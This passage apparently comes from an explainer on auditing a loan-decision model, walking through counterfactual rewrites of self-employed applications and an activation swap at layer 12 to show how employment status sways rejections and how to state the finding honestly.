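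Next, the auditor takes 500 applications from self-employed people, of which the model rejected 200. The auditor rewrites each one to describe an employee with the same income, debts and documents. The model now rejects 170. It approves 35 applications that it had rejected, and rejects 5 that it had approved. Rewording an unrelated sentence instead changes only 3 decisions. So changing employment status alone lowers the rejection rate from 40% to 34%, which accounts for 6 points of the 20-point gap between the two groups. The rest must come from other differences, such as income.

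This shows that employment status affects the model's decisions, but not that the feature at layer 12 is involved. To test that, the auditor reruns each original application, but at layer 12 replaces the value along the probe's direction with the value from the rewritten version. This turns 30 of the same 35 rejections into approvals, whereas random changes of the same size turn at most one. Separate probes confirm that the swap changed the encoded employment status and barely affected the encoded income or debts. The auditor can therefore say that the model uses this feature.

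If one of those 30 applicants asks why the model rejected her, the auditor can tell her that the model would have approved her application if it had described an employee with the same income, debts and documents. The auditor can't say this to the 165 people whom the model still rejected after the rewriting. Employment status may have lowered their scores too, but their debts may have been enough for a rejection anyway.

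One ambiguity remains. The rewritten applications also name an employer, which the originals did not, so the model may be responding to the missing name instead of to self-employment. Applications from employees who left out their employer's name could separate the two. Without that test, the auditor could replace the original claim with this one:

We took 500 applications from self-employed people and described each applicant as an employee instead, keeping income, debts and documents the same. This lowered the rejection rate from 40% to 34%. Of the 35 rejections that became approvals, 30 also became approvals when we changed only one feature at layer 12. We have not separated the effect of self-employment from the effect of having no named employer.

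The probe might have been enough if the bank had only wanted to send self-employed applicants to a specialist adviser, though reading the employment field on the form would have been easier.
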